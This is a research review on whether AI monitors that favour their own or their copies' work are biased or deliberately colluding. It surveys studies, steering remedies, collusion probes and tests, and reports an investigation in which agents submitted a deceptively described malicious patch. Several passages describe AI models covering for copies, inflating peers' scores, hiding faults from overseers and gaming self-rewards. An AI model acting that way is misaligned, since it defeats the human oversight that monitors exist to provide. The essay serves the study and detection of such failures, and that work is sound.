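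Some methods of self-training reward a model for agreeing with itself instead of relying on a verdict. The model answers a question many times, and its most common answer counts as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this worked about as well at first as training on the right answers, but that the model later optimised consistency at the expense of correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model with three billion weights improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps. It had drifted towards giving a single output, which maximises agreement whether or not the output is correct.

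Self-grading doesn't always end like this. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) collected a model's majority answers before training and graded it against those fixed answers. On new questions, the model did about as well as one trained with the answer key. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports steadier training when the reward doesn't come from the current version of the model. The danger seems greatest when a model can change its own reward signal during training, although Yue and Vance also trained for only 120 steps and kept the model close to its starting point, which may partly explain their result.

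#### A few verdicts about one kind of question

Yue and Vance's other results show that a judge's honest error can be almost as narrow as the colluding monitor's single miss. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 750 factual questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The model gave twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and a strict judge, which accepted only answers it rated above 98%, rejected eleven of them. One was "Rome" for the Roman Republic, which the judge gave a 96% chance of being right.

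After training, the model replied "I don't know" to questions about 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known, though none of them had appeared in its training. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set them by hand in a more lenient grader and changed nothing else. The model refused questions about 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. The overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. Using a majority vote of five judges did nearly as much damage, because the judges shared the doubt.

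In Yue and Vance's experiments, wrong verdicts on individual answers hardly spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. This seems to conflict with Zhou's finding that a model learned to write convincing mistakes on problems it hadn't seen. The results may differ because Zhou's model wrote out its reasoning, which can become more persuasive in general, while Yue and Vance's models gave short factual answers. The form of an answer did carry over. In all eight runs, a judge that rewarded long answers taught models to write long answers to new questions.

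These errors were overly strict verdicts, and leniency about one kind of unsafe code might not spread in the same way. If it did, a biased judge could teach a coding model a narrow bad habit that nobody intended and that the usual totals wouldn't show. A colluding judge might use equally few verdicts to teach a habit it had chosen, but this is speculation, because none of these experiments involved a judge with an aim.

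### Remedies for bias and for collusion

The simplest remedy is to move the review into a fresh conversation, which Khullar and colleagues consider a relatively easy way to avoid the commitment effect. Tastes, mistaken beliefs and aims that come from training would remain. The move would remove an aim only if it had arisen in the old conversation.

Using a judge from another developer is more relevant to collusion, since models trained separately have less reason to share an aim, but it offers no guarantee. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, evaluators protected human colleagues about as much as AI ones, so a motive to protect somebody doesn't require shared weights. As a remedy for bias, using another developer's judge stops a model from grading its own text but leaves many shared errors in place. When Zhou trained a Qwen model against a Llama judge, the judge still ended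 up accepting a share of answers 40 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

Hiding who wrote the work helps only a little. In Mahbub and Feng's tests, replacing a few words made judges slightly fairer, but the bias from shared beliefs remained even after a full paraphrase. Li and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4, using pairs of answers that people had already judged. Their measure was the share of losing answers by GPT-4's student models that GPT-4 wrongly preferred, minus the share of the students' winning answers that it wrongly rejected. It started at 17.8, rose slightly to 18.7 after paraphrasing and 18.3 with a change to the prompt, and fell to 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned first. Only adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples made a large difference, lowering it to 7.3. But such an adjustment corrects an average tendency, and the colluding monitor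 in the example has almost no average error. Hiding the author could hamper a colluding monitor if its motive depends on whose work it is reviewing, but the content may reveal the author.

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before it judges the one under review. When Zhou told the self-trained model's judge to recompute each problem and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, with the other answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. It could solve 93% of the problems on its own, so it had mostly been deferring to the answer it was shown. The method doesn't help a judge that can't solve the task, and it made the smallest judge slightly worse on programming problems. It also needs an answer that can be matched exactly, which is rarely available when reviewing a large code change, and it assumes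 that the judge reports its own answer honestly.

#### Steering the judge from inside

A more invasive approach is to alter the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. Three other models voted on which summary was better. The researchers counted a verdict as biased when Llama picked its own summary but most of the other models picked GPT-3.5's.

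Barzdukas and colleagues then looked for a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations at one layer of a model to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. One method averaged the judge's activations over unbiased verdicts and subtracted the average over biased ones. The other adjusted a vector step by step until the judge became more likely to choose the rival's summary in biased cases. They did this both without telling the judge who wrote the summaries and with the summaries labelled as the judge's own or another model's. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a version of the judge on the other models' verdicts.

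Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the biased verdicts, while fine-tuning changed 49%. But the vectors also changed many sound verdicts. The last column of the table shows what this would mean for a hypothetical set of 300 comparisons, 100 of each kind. The unmodified judge gets 200 right.

| Intervention | Biased self-picks changed | Sound self-picks changed | Sound picks of the rival changed | Right out of 300 |
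|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 230 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 187 |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% | 184 |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 200 |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% | 62 |

On this mix, no vector improves on the unmodified judge. The averaged vectors reverse nearly every verdict in which the judge picked its own summary, whether or not the verdict was right, so they seem to push the judge towards the other summary more than towards the better one. They would do better on a set with a larger share of biased verdicts. Fine-tuning may look better than it should because the researchers trained the fine-tuned judge on examples of all three kinds.

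The labels are also shaky. In a check against human opinion, people agreed with the three models on 80.2% of all verdicts but on only 43.8% of those labelled biased, so many of the verdicts that steering "corrected" may have been right already. A written reminder about self-preference, used as a baseline, reportedly changed none of the biased verdicts but all of the sound self-picks, which is hard to believe and may be a reporting error. All this evidence comes from one small, old judge working on one kind of text.

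#### Why a motive can survive

These remedies remove something the bias depends on, such as the patch's position in the conversation, its recognisable style or the influence of an answer already written. A motive to collude needn't depend on any of these, since a monitor that approves an action because of the outcome it expects can still expect that outcome when the code looks unfamiliar or appears in a new conversation.

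Steering could in principle act on a motive if researchers knew what it looked like in the activations. But Barzdukas and colleagues built their vectors from ordinary verdicts about summaries, and a motive that affects one verdict in a hundred would barely show up in such a sample. The same problem makes it hard to judge whether a remedy has worked. A remedy that cuts the biased monitor's misses from 20 to 10 has corrected ten ordinary errors. The colluding monitor made no ordinary errors, so the same remedy could leave its one miss uncorrected.

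## Whether evidence of one is evidence of the other

Suppose a developer tests the model that reviewed the opening patch and finds that it often picks its own wrong answers over correct ones. She may start to worry that it would also knowingly cover for a copy of itself. To get from the finding to the worry, she needs four premises:

1. The monitor recognises its own work, including work by its copies.
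2. Recognising the work makes the monitor favour it.
3. The monitor does this in safety reviews as well as in ordinary grading.
4. Passing the unsafe work serves an aim that the monitor shares with the copy that wrote it.

A monitor could recognise its own work and habitually favour familiar work without trying to bring about any outcome through its verdicts. Collusion also requires a shared aim, and studies of self-preference don't test for one.

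### Recognising a copy's work

Much of the evidence for self-recognition comes from tests in which a model sees two texts and identifies the one it wrote. A code monitor usually sees only one patch. When Panickssery and colleagues showed their models one summary at a time, all three became worse at recognising their own, and only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart with any real accuracy. Even GPT-4 very rarely labelled a summary as its own, including those it had written. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports similar results. Most models scored below the study's 90% baseline and missed nearly all of their own texts because they rarely labelled any text as theirs.

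A model may react differently to its own text even if it can't say that it wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when one token gets almost all of it. Five models from different developers each read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some by the other four models. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. Models trained only to predict text didn't show it, but it appeared after developers trained them to act as assistants.

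A second copy could react to a patch in this way without remembering writing it, because it only has to find the code predictable. But this is close to the familiarity effect, and a model can find code predictable without knowing who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models could also report, when asked, that somebody had put words into their side of the conversation, but these reports relied on a different mechanism from the drop in entropy.

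*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models might also recognise their own outputs by comparing a text with what they had earlier intended to write. That could help a model that reviews its own patch in the same conversation. It wouldn't help a separate instance, which never had the intention.

There is good evidence that a monitor can be sensitive to a copy's work, but much weaker evidence that it can identify the author of a single patch. Sensitivity is enough for a habit of leniency, but a monitor that set out to protect its copies would have to know, or at least guess well, which work was theirs.

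### Whether recognition causes the leniency

Models that are better at recognising their own work tend to favour it more, but that doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A model might instead decide which answer is better and then claim it as its own. Panickssery and colleagues argued against this explanation for their fine-tuned models, but other tests suggest that it does happen. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models, asked to find their own answer, picked whichever one they thought was best. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they had written the earlier messages in a coding session. Some of them, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim sessions that had solved the problem than sessions that had failed. If models claim work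 because they think it is good, recognition and preference will be correlated even if recognition doesn't influence the verdict.

The four additional judges Mahbub and Feng tested also show how loosely the two can be connected. The table shows how often each judge identified its own answers and how often it picked the right answer when its own was wrong.

| Judge | Identified its own answers | Right when its own answer was wrong |
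|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 8% | 27% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 67% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76% | 28% |

Mistral Small and GPT-OSS 20B stuck to their own wrong answers about equally often, although Mistral Small almost never identified its own work and GPT-OSS 20B usually did. Four judges are too few to establish a pattern. Mistral Small's identification score of 8% is also odd, because guessing would give 50%. It may have been able to tell the answers apart but denied writing its own. Still, a judge clearly can favour its own answers without being willing to say they are its own.

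Some of the apparent self-preference also disappears when researchers account for how readily the judge accepts other models' mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to five judges that reasoned before choosing between answers to mathematics problems. Apparent self-preference fell from a range of 16% to 47% to a range of −7% to 19%, and remained statistically significant for three of the five judges.

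#### From grading to safety reviews

Khullar and colleagues provide the best evidence that leniency extends to safety verdicts. The models they tested judged insecure code and risky actions, as well as ordinary mistakes, more leniently when the conversation presented them as the model's own. But the developer is worried about a separate copy that receives the patch in a new conversation. The tests used that setup as their baseline, so they can't show whether a monitor is lenient in it.

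Mahbub and Feng warn that a model used to detect scheming or cheating by the same model may miss some of it. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but they didn't test it, since their experiments covered only reading questions and short programs. Choosing between two answers to a question about a story is rather different from deciding whether a patch is safe, and the size of self-preference varies a lot even between more similar tasks.

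### Ability without a motive

Suppose further experiments confirmed that models recognise their copies' code and pass too much of it for that reason. The developer would know that her monitor was biased, but she still wouldn't know whether it passed the code to achieve some goal.

Panickssery and colleagues use the word "self" without claiming that a model has any notion of itself, and they point out that a model could prefer its own text without recognising it as its own. Their definition of self-preference depends only on the pattern of a model's verdicts, so a simple program that gave extra points for certain phrases would qualify if it also wrote in those phrases.

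The judges in these experiments also had little to gain. In Mahbub and Feng's test, the judges were told that the user wanted to choose the correct answer for their records. Nothing in the request suggested that the choice would affect the judge, a copy of it or any other model. The judges still favoured their own wrong answers. This bias need not have served any aim of theirs, although one could be invented to fit it. A bias that appears when nothing is at stake should also appear in models without such aims.

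To test for a motive, researchers would have to change the consequences of a verdict while keeping the work being judged the same. The peer-preservation experiments attached consequences to a grade, and some evaluators responded to them, but the peers had no chance to share the evaluator's aim.

### The best case for a link

A more careful version of the argument is that self-preference isn't collusion but makes collusion easier. To protect its copies, a monitor would need some way to identify their work, and self-recognition is one. Models seem to acquire some self-recognition from ordinary assistant training, without anyone intending it, and larger models have more. Brief fine-tuning can make it much stronger. Panickssery and colleagues expect self-recognition to affect many interactions between models besides grading.

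A developer who finds that her monitor is good at recognising its own work has lost one reason to think that it couldn't collude. That reason was never very strong, because if a company is known to use the same model to write code and to monitor it, the monitor could guess that it was reviewing a copy's work even if it couldn't recognise the code.

One could further argue that a habit of leniency might become deliberate. Suppose a developer trains a coding model and its reviewer together and rewards both whenever a patch is accepted. At first the reviewer passes some bad patches because they look fine to it, and training makes this more common. Occasionally the reviewer notices a bug and passes the patch anyway. It gets the same reward, so training strengthens that behaviour too. After enough rounds, the reviewer might have learned to disregard the bugs it notices, and perhaps to value accepted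 patches for their own sake, an aim it would share with the coding model.

There is evidence that training can strengthen self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-bias grew when models learned from their own feedback, and Zhou's self-grading model became more willing to accept its own wrong answers. But that model seems mostly to have deferred to whatever answer it was shown, which is different from seeing an error and hiding it. None of these experiments found a model that went from unwitting bias to concealing faults it had noticed, so the claim that training could cause this shift is plausible but has no direct evidence.

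The story also depends on the developer rewarding the reviewer for passing patches. If she rewards it for finding real bugs, training should have the opposite effect.

### What loyalty should respond to

If a monitor passes a patch out of loyalty to itself or its copies, telling it "you wrote this" should make it more lenient. Khullar and colleagues found that such statements barely changed security ratings, while moving the same sort of patch into the model's own turn changed them a lot. This is the strongest evidence that the leniency they measured isn't loyalty, because the statement and the patch's position give a monitor the same information about who wrote the patch.

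The entropy results offer a possible explanation that doesn't involve a motive. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model was most confident when its own text appeared in its own turn, and less confident when the same text appeared in the user's turn. Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency when the model had written the patch and the patch appeared in the model's own turn. A sentence that merely claims authorship changes neither the text nor its position, so it might not affect the relevant mechanism. This connection is speculative because Asvin G. and Lindsey measured confidence about the next word, not ratings of risk.

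Chae and colleagues complicate the case against loyalty, since all ten of their judges scored story ingredients higher when the selection was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 gave no bonus to selections labelled as its own and only marked down those labelled as another model's. When the test was repeated on written research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and also raised scores for novelty and excitement, but it lowered scores for feasibility by about 0.1. A loyal judge would have no obvious reason to rate its own proposal as less feasible. Perhaps the label activates a learned association, such as that a model's ideas are exciting but impractical.

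A plain statement of authorship can therefore influence a judge on matters of taste, but it has so far had little effect on judgments of code security, where it would matter more if a judge covered for a copy of itself.

#### Whether a strategic model would believe the label

Someone who suspects collusion can reply that a strategic model might not believe the label. Anyone can type "you wrote this", and people who test models have an obvious reason to do so. A monitor that suspected it was being tested would gain nothing by rating the patch leniently.

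Models sometimes reject a claim of authorship. Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of things, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and then inserted text into the model's side of the conversation that argued for the option it normally rejected. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether all of this was its own writing, it disowned between 9% and 35% of the inserted passages, depending on the insertion method, and none of its genuine ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was much less discerning about coding sessions, disowning nearly all of them, including most of the successful ones it had actually produced. In one of Khullar and colleagues' tests, some models also refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, and the researchers left those cases out of the analysis.

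So a model could realistically distrust a label, whether or not it has any strategy. It is harder to explain why the model would then trust the patch's position in the conversation, since developers can fake that too, as Khullar and colleagues did whenever they presented another model's patch as the rater's own. A model might still find position more convincing than a label, because any user can make a claim about who wrote something, but ordinary users can rarely alter the model's side of a conversation.

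The reply is that a colluding monitor would respond to labels as weakly as an innocent one does. Even if that is true, it does little to link self-preference to collusion, because a weak response would then be evidence neither for nor against collusion.

### How much the estimate should change

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let C mean that a model would collude in the sense defined earlier, and let E be a piece of evidence:

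$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(E \mid C)\,P(C) + P(E \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of models would collude, and that 90% of those models and 80% of the rest show self-preference. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would collude. Self-preference would appear in 90 of those and in 7,920 of the other 9,900, for a total of 8,010 models. A developer who finds self-preference in her monitor should therefore raise her estimate of the probability that it would collude only from 1% to about 1.1%, or 90 in 8,010.

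Suppose instead that she finds knowing concealment, such as a record in which the monitor identifies the bug, acknowledges that it should report it, and decides not to. Perhaps 30% of colluding models would ever leave such a trace, compared with 0.3% of the others, some of which might do it out of one-sided protection. That gives 30 colluding models and about 30 others, so the probability of collusion rises to about 50%.

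Self-preference is much weaker evidence of collusion than concealment, even though 90% of colluding models show self-preference and only 30% show concealment. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common the behavior is among colluding models than among other models. Self-preference is 1.125 times as common among colluding models, while concealment is 100 times as common. The table applies these figures to different prior probabilities of collusion.

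| Probability of collusion beforehand | After finding self-preference | After finding no self-preference | After finding knowing concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.05% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 92% |

The 80% figure for non-colluding models may be too high. In the equal-quality test by Yang and colleagues, only eight of 20 models favoured themselves. If 40% of non-colluding models show self-preference and the other figures stay the same, finding it raises the probability of collusion from 1% to 2.2%. But lowering this figure while leaving the one for colluding models at 90% means assuming that colluding models are much more prone to self-preference, which is the link in question. Nobody has measured self-preference in a group of models known to collude.

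Repeating the test wouldn't help much. If the developer found self-preference on ten tasks and treated the results as independent, her estimate of the probability of collusion would rise from 1% to 3.2% under the original figures. Even that increase would be too large, because a single preference for the model's own style could produce all ten results.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in monitoring groups of AI agents for collusion. Agents with similar designs or training data may act alike without coordinating, and they may leave no record comparable to the minutes of a cartel's meetings. Evidence that agents knowingly concealed what they were doing would be closer to such a record, and much harder to explain by shared training alone.

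### A fair record in ordinary grading

The developer might make the reverse inference and trust her monitor with safety reviews because it shows no sign of favouring its own work when it grades essays and mathematics answers.

With the figures above, 10 of the 100 colluding models would grade fairly, as would 1,980 of the 9,900 others. Fair grading would therefore cut the probability that a model is colluding from 1% to 0.5%. That is a larger proportional change than finding self-preference would produce, because fair grading is the rarer result.

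However, this assumes that colluding models don't deliberately grade more fairly than they habitually would. A strategic monitor has little reason to favour a copy's answer to a mathematics problem, because doing so wouldn't advance their shared aim, and a developer who noticed might stop using the model as a monitor. If 25 of the 100 colluding models graded fairly instead of 10, a fair record would raise the probability slightly, to 1.2%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so it is unclear whether a fair record should raise or lower the estimate.

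A monitor might also grade fairly because it has little preference for its own style. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which favoured other models' answers in the equal-quality test, may simply prefer how other models write. That result is almost no evidence of what it would do if a verdict affected its goals.

A search that finds no knowing concealment is only slightly more reassuring. In the invented figures, 70% of colluding models would leave no trace of it, so finding none would lower the probability of collusion from 1% to 0.7%.

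### Leniency without scheming

Khullar and colleagues think that self-attribution bias probably has different causes from collusion by scheming monitors but similar consequences, because in both cases a monitor judges an action more leniently when it recognises itself as the author. They conclude that finding such collusion-like failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming, and that ruling out intentional scheming isn't enough to rule out these failures.

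Both conclusions depend on their judgement that the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming. They didn't test this separately, so some of the leniency could have been deliberate. But the same bias appeared when models answered multiple-choice questions: they tended to rate an option more highly after choosing it. It is hard to see what a scheming model would gain from that, and a general tendency for models to stand by what they have just done explains both the higher ratings and the leniency.

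"May not be decisive" still allows that some lenient verdicts could be strong evidence of collusion, for instance if a monitor passed a patch only when flagging it would have got a copy of itself deleted. Khullar and colleagues' argument applies to average leniency across many actions with no such pattern.

Their other conclusion has more immediate consequences for the developer. Even if she could prove that her monitor had no hidden aims, she would still have to measure how much unsafe code it passes under realistic conditions. The size of the problem in practice remains uncertain, partly because the researchers had few cases in which a model had done something seriously harmful of its own accord.

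## How to tell which one produced a lenient verdict

In July and August 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Three people couldn't read about 1,300 long transcripts in the six days they had, so they gave most of the reading to other instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of those instances were therefore reviewing transcripts from copies of themselves.

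METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages that were hard to check, and that the investigators had to take much of this work on trust. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, reports that Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

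One transcript illustrates the uncritical reading that METR warned about. An agent had submitted a malicious code change with an innocuous description, and the analysis agent that wrote this up never clearly said that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked another analysis agent to look again. It suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the agent under review had approval from "the board", a message board where the agents under review talked to each other. Albergotti compares this argument to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

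METR didn't see either analysis agent straightforwardly lie, and had no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception. But it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied somewhere in its analysis, and it wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and METR thought that reading about this might have made collusion more salient to the analysis agents.

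The investigators could not tell what had made the report lenient. Several tests could have narrowed down the cause, because inability, unintended bias and collusion would produce different results.

| What the tester changes or checks | Inability | Unintended bias | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears to have written the work | No change | Leniency changes if it depends on how the conversation presents the work | Leniency changes if the monitor believes the claim |
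| The style of the work | No change | Leniency falls, unless a shared belief causes it | Little change if the monitor can identify the author in other ways |
| What the verdict will lead to | No change | Usually no change | Verdicts follow the outcome, even when the rule is reversed |
| How serious the fault is | The hardest faults get through | Faults near the threshold get through | Faults that serve the shared aim get through |
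| The monitor's reasoning | Doesn't mention the fault | Misses the fault or plays it down | May name the fault and a reason to hide it |

### Changing the apparent author

In this test, the monitor reviews the same patch in separate conversations, and only the stated author changes. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a version in which Claude and OpenAI's Codex graded 25 pieces of Python code at five levels of quality, attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. It found no meaningful evidence that either model graded code higher when the label named its own company's model.

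Anthropic ran a similar test in which its models rated transcripts with and without being told that Claude had written them. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, according to *Section 4b*, an outside reader's summary of the Mythos Preview safety report. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Claude more, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

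A monitor can pass the label test and still go easy on its own work. Khullar and colleagues found strong leniency when a patch appeared in the model's own turn but almost none when it was only labeled as the model's, so the tester should vary where the patch appears as well as its label. A colluding monitor could also pass, either because it treats the label as unreliable or because leniency in the test would not further its aim.

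A clear effect would be ambiguous too. Suppose a monitor marks down the opening patch when the label names a small, outdated model. The lower score may reflect a reasonable guess about quality, since small models write more bugs. Assigning labels at random shows that the label caused the difference, but not whether the monitor acted on loyalty, a learned association or a fair expectation about the author.

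### Disguising the style

Another model can rewrite the patch so that it does the same thing but looks different. If the monitor then flags the bug it had passed, its leniency probably depended on the original style. Leniency caused by a shared belief should persist after the rewrite, and so should leniency caused by a strategic aim if the monitor can still guess whose work it is reading.

The amount of rewriting can change the conclusion. Mahbub and Feng found that changing two words made judges fairer, but the preference for their own answers returned when the judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both sounded like its own. Someone who tried only the paraphrase would have concluded that style played no part. It's therefore safer to test both a light and a heavy rewrite, and to have a model other than the monitor do the rewriting.

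The rewrite can also change the fault. When Mahbub and Feng restyled programs, they checked that each new version matched the original's results on every test supplied with the exercise. That is adequate for short exercises, but much less so for security. If such tests used only small values of n, the opening patch would pass with or without the missing size check. The rewriting model might add the check, in which case the monitor would rightly pass the new version and the tester would wrongly conclude that the monitor was still being lenient. Or the rewrite might make the omission more obvious, and the monitor could flag it for that reason rather than because the style had changed. Showing both versions to an unrelated monitor would help detect either problem.

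### Changing what the verdict leads to

The most direct test for a motive is to keep the work fixed and change what the judge is told a score will lead to. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on three judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each judge assessed the same 1,520 responses, ranging from safe to overtly harmful, under four conditions. In one, the judge was told nothing about consequences. In the other three, its instructions said that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

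All three judges became somewhat more lenient. DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest drop on the two safety benchmarks. It called 33.1% of one benchmark's subtly harmful responses unsafe when scores had no consequences and 23.3% when high scores led to deployment. Most effects were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for each judge and condition, but averaging their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks gives only 0.3 to 2.6.

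Gupta and colleagues had expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, because an unsafe model would then reach more people. The judges were more lenient instead, so the researchers suspect a trained habit of avoiding conflict whenever an evaluation seems important, rather than a calculation about consequences. The result supports this explanation less than it seems to, because a judge that wanted to help the reviewed model would also be lenient when a high score would get the model deployed.

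The other two conditions provide a better argument against calculation. A judge that cared about the reviewed model's survival should respond more strongly to a permanent shutdown than to retraining. On the two safety benchmarks, all three judges responded less strongly to shutdown, with an average drop of 1.3 points, compared with 2.2 for retraining.

Gupta and colleagues didn't try the reversed rule, in which a high score would get the model shut down, and they had no control condition with an unimportant extra sentence. The baseline instructions only told the judge that it was a helpful assistant, while the others added a paragraph of "important context", so any added paragraph might have shifted the verdicts a little. The judges also had no particular reason to think that the reviewed model was a copy of themselves.

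Even a well-controlled version can give misleading results. The monitor might take a mention of shutdown as a hint about which verdict the user wants, and go along with the user instead of protecting the model. It might also notice that the scenario is artificial. If its verdicts follow the outcome under both rules, that is good evidence that it is trying to protect the other model. But as in the peer-preservation experiments, it wouldn't show whether the other model shared that aim or was counting on the help.

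### Comparing trivial and serious faults

A monitor that flags a misspelt variable name but passes a missing size check looks suspicious. A colluding monitor might well do this, since reporting trivial faults makes it seem diligent without hindering the collusion.

But ordinary judges do this too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that was checking a contract and correctly identified the worst problem, a clause that locked the customer in for three years. The judge failed the agent's work for not also flagging a stray punctuation mark. That mistake was too strict, so it is hard to explain as a cover-up. The same paper reports that judges give too much credit to tidy code with good names and comments, and too little weight to defects that only show up when someone thinks through what the code will do. The missing size check is a defect of this kind.

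Serious faults are often harder to see than trivial ones, so the tester has to compare faults of equal difficulty. For example, the tester could pair the missing check with another serious memory bug that other monitors catch about equally often but that would be useless to an attacker. An incompetent monitor should miss both at similar rates, while one colluding to leave a way into the program might pass only the exploitable one. The tester would also need to know how often the monitor passes equally faulty work by other models, the comparison Roytburg and colleagues built into their baseline.

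An unintended bias should affect borderline cases most, and Gupta and colleagues saw roughly this pattern. On one benchmark, the threat of retraining cut Qwen2.5-72B's unsafe verdicts by 6.0 points for subtly harmful responses and by 1.3 points for overtly harmful ones, nearly all of which the model still caught.

The main difficulty is that the tester has to guess a colluding monitor's aim. If only one in 100 serious faults would serve that aim, a tester who picks serious faults at random needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one that would.

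### Reading the monitor's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer can often read it. In the peer-preservation study, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning showed that it inflated a score on purpose. Such reasoning is much stronger evidence of collusion than self-preference is.

To count as evidence of concealment, a monitor's reasoning should not only mention the fault but also show that the monitor knew it was supposed to report it and chose not to. A mention alone isn't enough because a monitor can name a danger and honestly dismiss it, as Anthropic's monitor did when it wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

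Explanations given after a verdict are much weaker evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* warns that a judge that must score before giving reasons commits to the score and then writes a justification. If the second copy in the opening case approved the patch and then explained that n is always small, it might have thought of that reason only after approving.

Reasoning written before the verdict can also leave out the real cause. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments for signs that it had considered the consequences and found none, although the consequences had shifted some of its verdicts. They concluded that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this kind of bias.

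The count of zero is hard to believe. The search terms included "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which one would expect to appear by chance at least a few times in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may not have worked as intended. The conclusion could still be right, because a model doesn't have to mention everything that influences it. For the same reason, a monitor could be biased or colluding even if its reasoning shows no sign of either.

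### Probing a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for collusion in its activations, using probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from the activations, such as whether the model is lying. In earlier studies, the best probes distinguished groups of agents that were secretly colluding from honest groups almost perfectly.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) explains why those scores were too good. In the earlier tests, every colluding agent had been instructed to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a near-perfect score by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent had decided to do. One of the earlier benchmarks also scored each discussion after the group had voted, when the outcome was already visible. In the paper's own experiments, a rule that only checked whether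 anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it.

In the main task, committees of three to eight instances of Qwen3-14B discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, only one of which the evidence supported. Some agents received a private instruction to steer the group towards the unsupported option without being noticed. Agents in the control group received the same instruction plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to follow it, and they almost always refused. A probe that detects collusion should flag the colluders but not the agents that refused.

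The published method did no better than chance at this, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. They then trained their own probe, counting refusers as honest. It separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing, so this probe, too, had mostly been relying on the prompt.

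To find out whether the activations contain the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction and told them the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 colluded and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate the two groups couldn't rely on the instruction, because every agent had received it. With the instruction removed, the probe distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, well above chance.

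The probe is still not a good alarm. The best version caught 45% of collusion attempts (95% interval 40% to 50%) at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of non-colluding discussions. If 100 out of 10,000 discussions involved collusion, the probe would catch 45 and raise 99 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be real. Training it on more examples didn't help. It was most often wrong about agents that had coordinated privately for honest reasons.

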